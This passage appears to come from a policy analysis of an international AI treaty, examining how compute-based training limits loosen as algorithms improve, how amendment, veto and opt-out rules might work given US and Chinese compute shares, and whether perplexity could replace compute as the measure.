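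The rows start at different stages of the amendment process. The 18 months for SOLAS start at adoption. Including the six months for which a proposal must circulate beforehand brings the drift to 100 if g is 10. The 600 days for the Novichok case include 407 days of proposals, objections and bargaining before adoption. Entry into force followed 193 days after adoption, about a third of the 18 months for SOLAS. If g is 10, the drift is a factor of 13 over the 407 days and 3.4 over the 193 days.

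The ozone figure leaves out at least six months of circulation before the meeting and any delay before the UN sends its notice. An emergency change under the AI drafts applies at once, but the new threshold is about 20 per cent too loose by the Council's deadline for confirming the change.

Drift multiplies, so a month spent drafting weakens the limit as much as a month spent waiting for objections. If g is 10 and governments argue about a new limit for two years, that alone weakens the old limit a hundredfold. Cutting the acceptance period from 18 months to six would then reduce the total drift from about 3,200-fold to about 320-fold, a large improvement that still leaves most of the problem unsolved. Drift also begins before the treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one or two years after publication, which would make the original 10^24 limit 10 to 100 times too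 loose on the first day.

The parties could allow for the delay by choosing a number that will be right when it takes effect, or a falling schedule like the one for CFCs, but they would need to know g. To offset 18 months of drift, the limit should fall to 3.5 × 10^23 if g is 2 and to 2.8 × 10^21 if g is 50, a 125-fold difference. With a six-month timetable the difference is fivefold, and with 30 days it is about 1.3-fold. I expect uncertainty about g to matter more in a negotiation than the drift itself, because governments that can plan for a known delay still can't agree on a forecast that its own author distrusts.

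Other proposals include frequent reviews. Scholefield and colleagues describe one draft treaty whose parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold and a paper that suggests revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If g is 10, a limit drifts tenfold between annual reviews and about 1.5-fold between reviews two months apart. None of the treaties in earlier sections has changed a central limit every two months.

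### Who could block a lower limit

Under SOLAS, parties with half the world's merchant tonnage can block an amendment. An AI treaty could copy this rule by counting computing power instead of tonnage. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report, cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of what came on the market in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 per cent by computing power but 18 per cent by number of chips, because it relies on weaker chips.

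The table applies those shares to the treaty with 100 parties. The results are calculations, and they assume that both countries have joined.

| What blocks the amendment | US alone | China alone | Both together | 34 parties with few chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections from half the world's AI compute | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Objections from more than a third of the parties | No | No | No | Yes |
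| Either of these, as in SOLAS | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One objection from any party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A compute-weighted rule would give the United States a veto that no other country could match, since all the others together would hold only 28 per cent. This result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, and Epoch AI used this to work from customs records, so it may have missed some chips made in China or smuggled there. But the missing chips would have to equal 44 per cent of everything it counted for the American share to fall to half.

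China would have little reason to join a treaty on those terms. Lowering the blocking share to 10 per cent would just about give China a veto, but the remaining countries hold roughly 18 per cent between them, so a coalition of them could also block. MIRI's draft instead names the United States and China as the two Council members with a veto, so their vetoes don't depend on a blocking share.

Shares of computing power also change much faster than shares of shipping. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts growth at 3.3 times a year. After a year at that rate, about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power would be new. The United States would lose its veto in that time only if it bought less than about 40 per cent of the new capacity, roughly half the share it has bought recently. That seems unlikely, but the parties would still need a trusted count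 every few months, and they would have to decide whether an American company's data centre abroad counts towards the United States' share or the host country's.

Counting one objection per state has the opposite problem. If blocking takes 34 objections, the United States and China need 32 allies, and they may prefer to leave the treaty rather than look for them. If one objection is enough, a country with no AI data centres can keep the limit at 10^24 for everyone. Since that limit weakens over time even without an amendment, blocking a cut has the same effect as voting for a gradual increase.

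### If a leading AI state opts out

An opt-out clause would remove the veto but let the United States or China keep the old limit. Suppose the other parties cut the limit to 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the United States opts out. American developers could then use about 30 times as much computation per run as anyone else, and the new limit would not apply to the country with 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

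That would change the other parties' reasons to comply. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint needs mutual assurance. Complying would also bring less benefit, because a dangerous model trained under an American opt-out could end up anywhere. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and the files of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. When Norway hunts whales under its objection, other countries' restraint still saves some whales, but a country that complies with an AI limit gets much less protection if the leading developer carries on.

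China would still get some benefit from the limit if the United States opted out. Accidents would be less likely with fewer developers near the dangerous level, and a government may want to restrain its own companies whatever the United States does. But China would probably opt out as soon as the United States did. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and China would presumably find pausing alone no more attractive than the United States would. The whaling convention's extra objection period would give China time to respond before the new limit bound it. If both countries opted out, the limit would bind only states that are behind in AI.

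Binding those states would have some value, because a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI, and many governments and companies could afford that. But it's hard to see why those states would accept for long a limit thirty times stricter than the one for the two leading powers.

A state that opts out of one cut is still bound by the old limit, but a state that opts out of every cut gradually leaves the treaty in practice. If g is 10, after three years of opt-outs it could build with 10^24 FLOP what first took 10^27. Making objections reviewable, as in the South Pacific, would not help much, because it's unclear what a state could offer as an equivalent to a lower limit. The Montreal Protocol allows no opt-out from adjustments. Under that rule, a leading AI state would have to comply or withdraw, and knowing this, it might never join.

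An opt-out does less damage if the threshold only triggers audits. The other parties would lose information about American models, but their own audits would be a small burden and would still give them some information about domestic models.

### Lowering the limit and raising it

The same opt-out is almost harmless when the parties raise a limit. A state that refuses an increase stays under a stricter rule, much like the EU with its stricter aviation rules, and poses no threat to its neighbours. So a treaty could safely allow opt-outs from increases even if it allows none from cuts.

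A limit that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. The parties lose useful AI systems for a while, but they can raise the limit later. If the limit is too high, someone may train a dangerous model, and Barnett points out that other states may have no way to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. This is a good argument for letting cuts take effect quickly, requiring explicit acceptance for increases, and limiting any emergency power to cuts.

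The whaling moratorium shows the risk in that design, because a minority can keep the moratorium in place. A government that expects the AI limit to be easy to lower but very hard to raise has reason to stay out of the treaty. The drafters might reassure it by setting a floor below which quick cuts can't take the limit, or by giving each cut an expiry date.

There is also a practical floor on how far the limit can fall. MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. If the parties cut the 10^24 limit just fast enough to offset the drift, it would reach 10^22 in two years with g at 10, or in a little over four with g at 3. Smaller training runs are also harder to detect. Barnett expects that if progress continued unabated, governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one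 consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. A faster amendment procedure could keep the legal limit in step with progress until then, but it would not prevent this.

### Replacing compute with another measure

A measure that already reflects better algorithms would not need such frequent cuts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. When developers improve their data or algorithms, perplexity falls even if computation stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would not weaken the way a limit on FLOP does. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who for this reason considers perplexity a much better guide than computation alone.

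But perplexity covers only the first stage of training. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A limit on perplexity would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that perplexity scores vary with the test data and with how a model splits text into pieces, which makes them hard to compare between companies.

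For a treaty, verification is probably the larger obstacle. Inspectors can estimate the computation in a training run from the chips and the time it takes, even before the run starts. They could check perplexity only after the model had been trained, and they would need access to the model and a secret test text that all the parties trust.

Changing the measure would also be a bigger legal step than changing the number, because it would alter which developers the treaty covers, what they must disclose and what inspectors may see. An AI treaty would probably allow the quick procedure for the number but require ratification for a new measure, even though that change might matter most. The Montreal Protocol makes a similar distinction between adjustments and amendments. Drafters could instead list two or three possible measures in the annex and let the parties choose between them by the quick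 procedure, so that states would at least know the options when they agreed to the treaty.

### The domestic step

Even a limit that binds a state internationally may not bind its companies. In *NRDC v. EPA*, a US court refused to enforce the ozone parties' later decisions as domestic law, so the United States would probably need a statute or a regulation to apply each new AI limit. Germany's constitution may require a vote in parliament. A legislature could pass one law that applies the annex "as amended", but opponents could object that it had handed its power to an international body. If the domestic step takes another year and g is 10, the limit will be another ten times looser before any company has to obey it.

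### The case for silence, and the case against it

The best argument for a tacit procedure holds even if g is low. China accepted the Stockholm Convention's 2015 listings six and a half years after they bound the parties that had stayed silent. With g at only 2, a delay that long would weaken a compute limit about 90-fold. Under a tacit procedure, busy governments would be bound on a known date, and companies could plan for it. Tacit acceptance is also best suited to changes like these cuts, which would each update a number that the parties knew would have to fall.

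However, AI computing power is concentrated in the United States and China, so whether a cut to the threshold works depends on them. Both would read every notice, and neither will be bound through an oversight. The other parties could accept by silence within months, and the treaty would still fail if either country refused.

That argument is strong against relying on tacit acceptance to overcome opposition, but weaker if both countries want the cut, because willing governments can be slow too, and a standing procedure could spare the United States a new treaty vote each time. The harder problem is that nobody knows g well enough to say what the new number should be. A small ministry would have a few months to judge an estimate on which experts differ by a factor of 25, and its silence would count as agreement to a ban restricting what its own companies may build.
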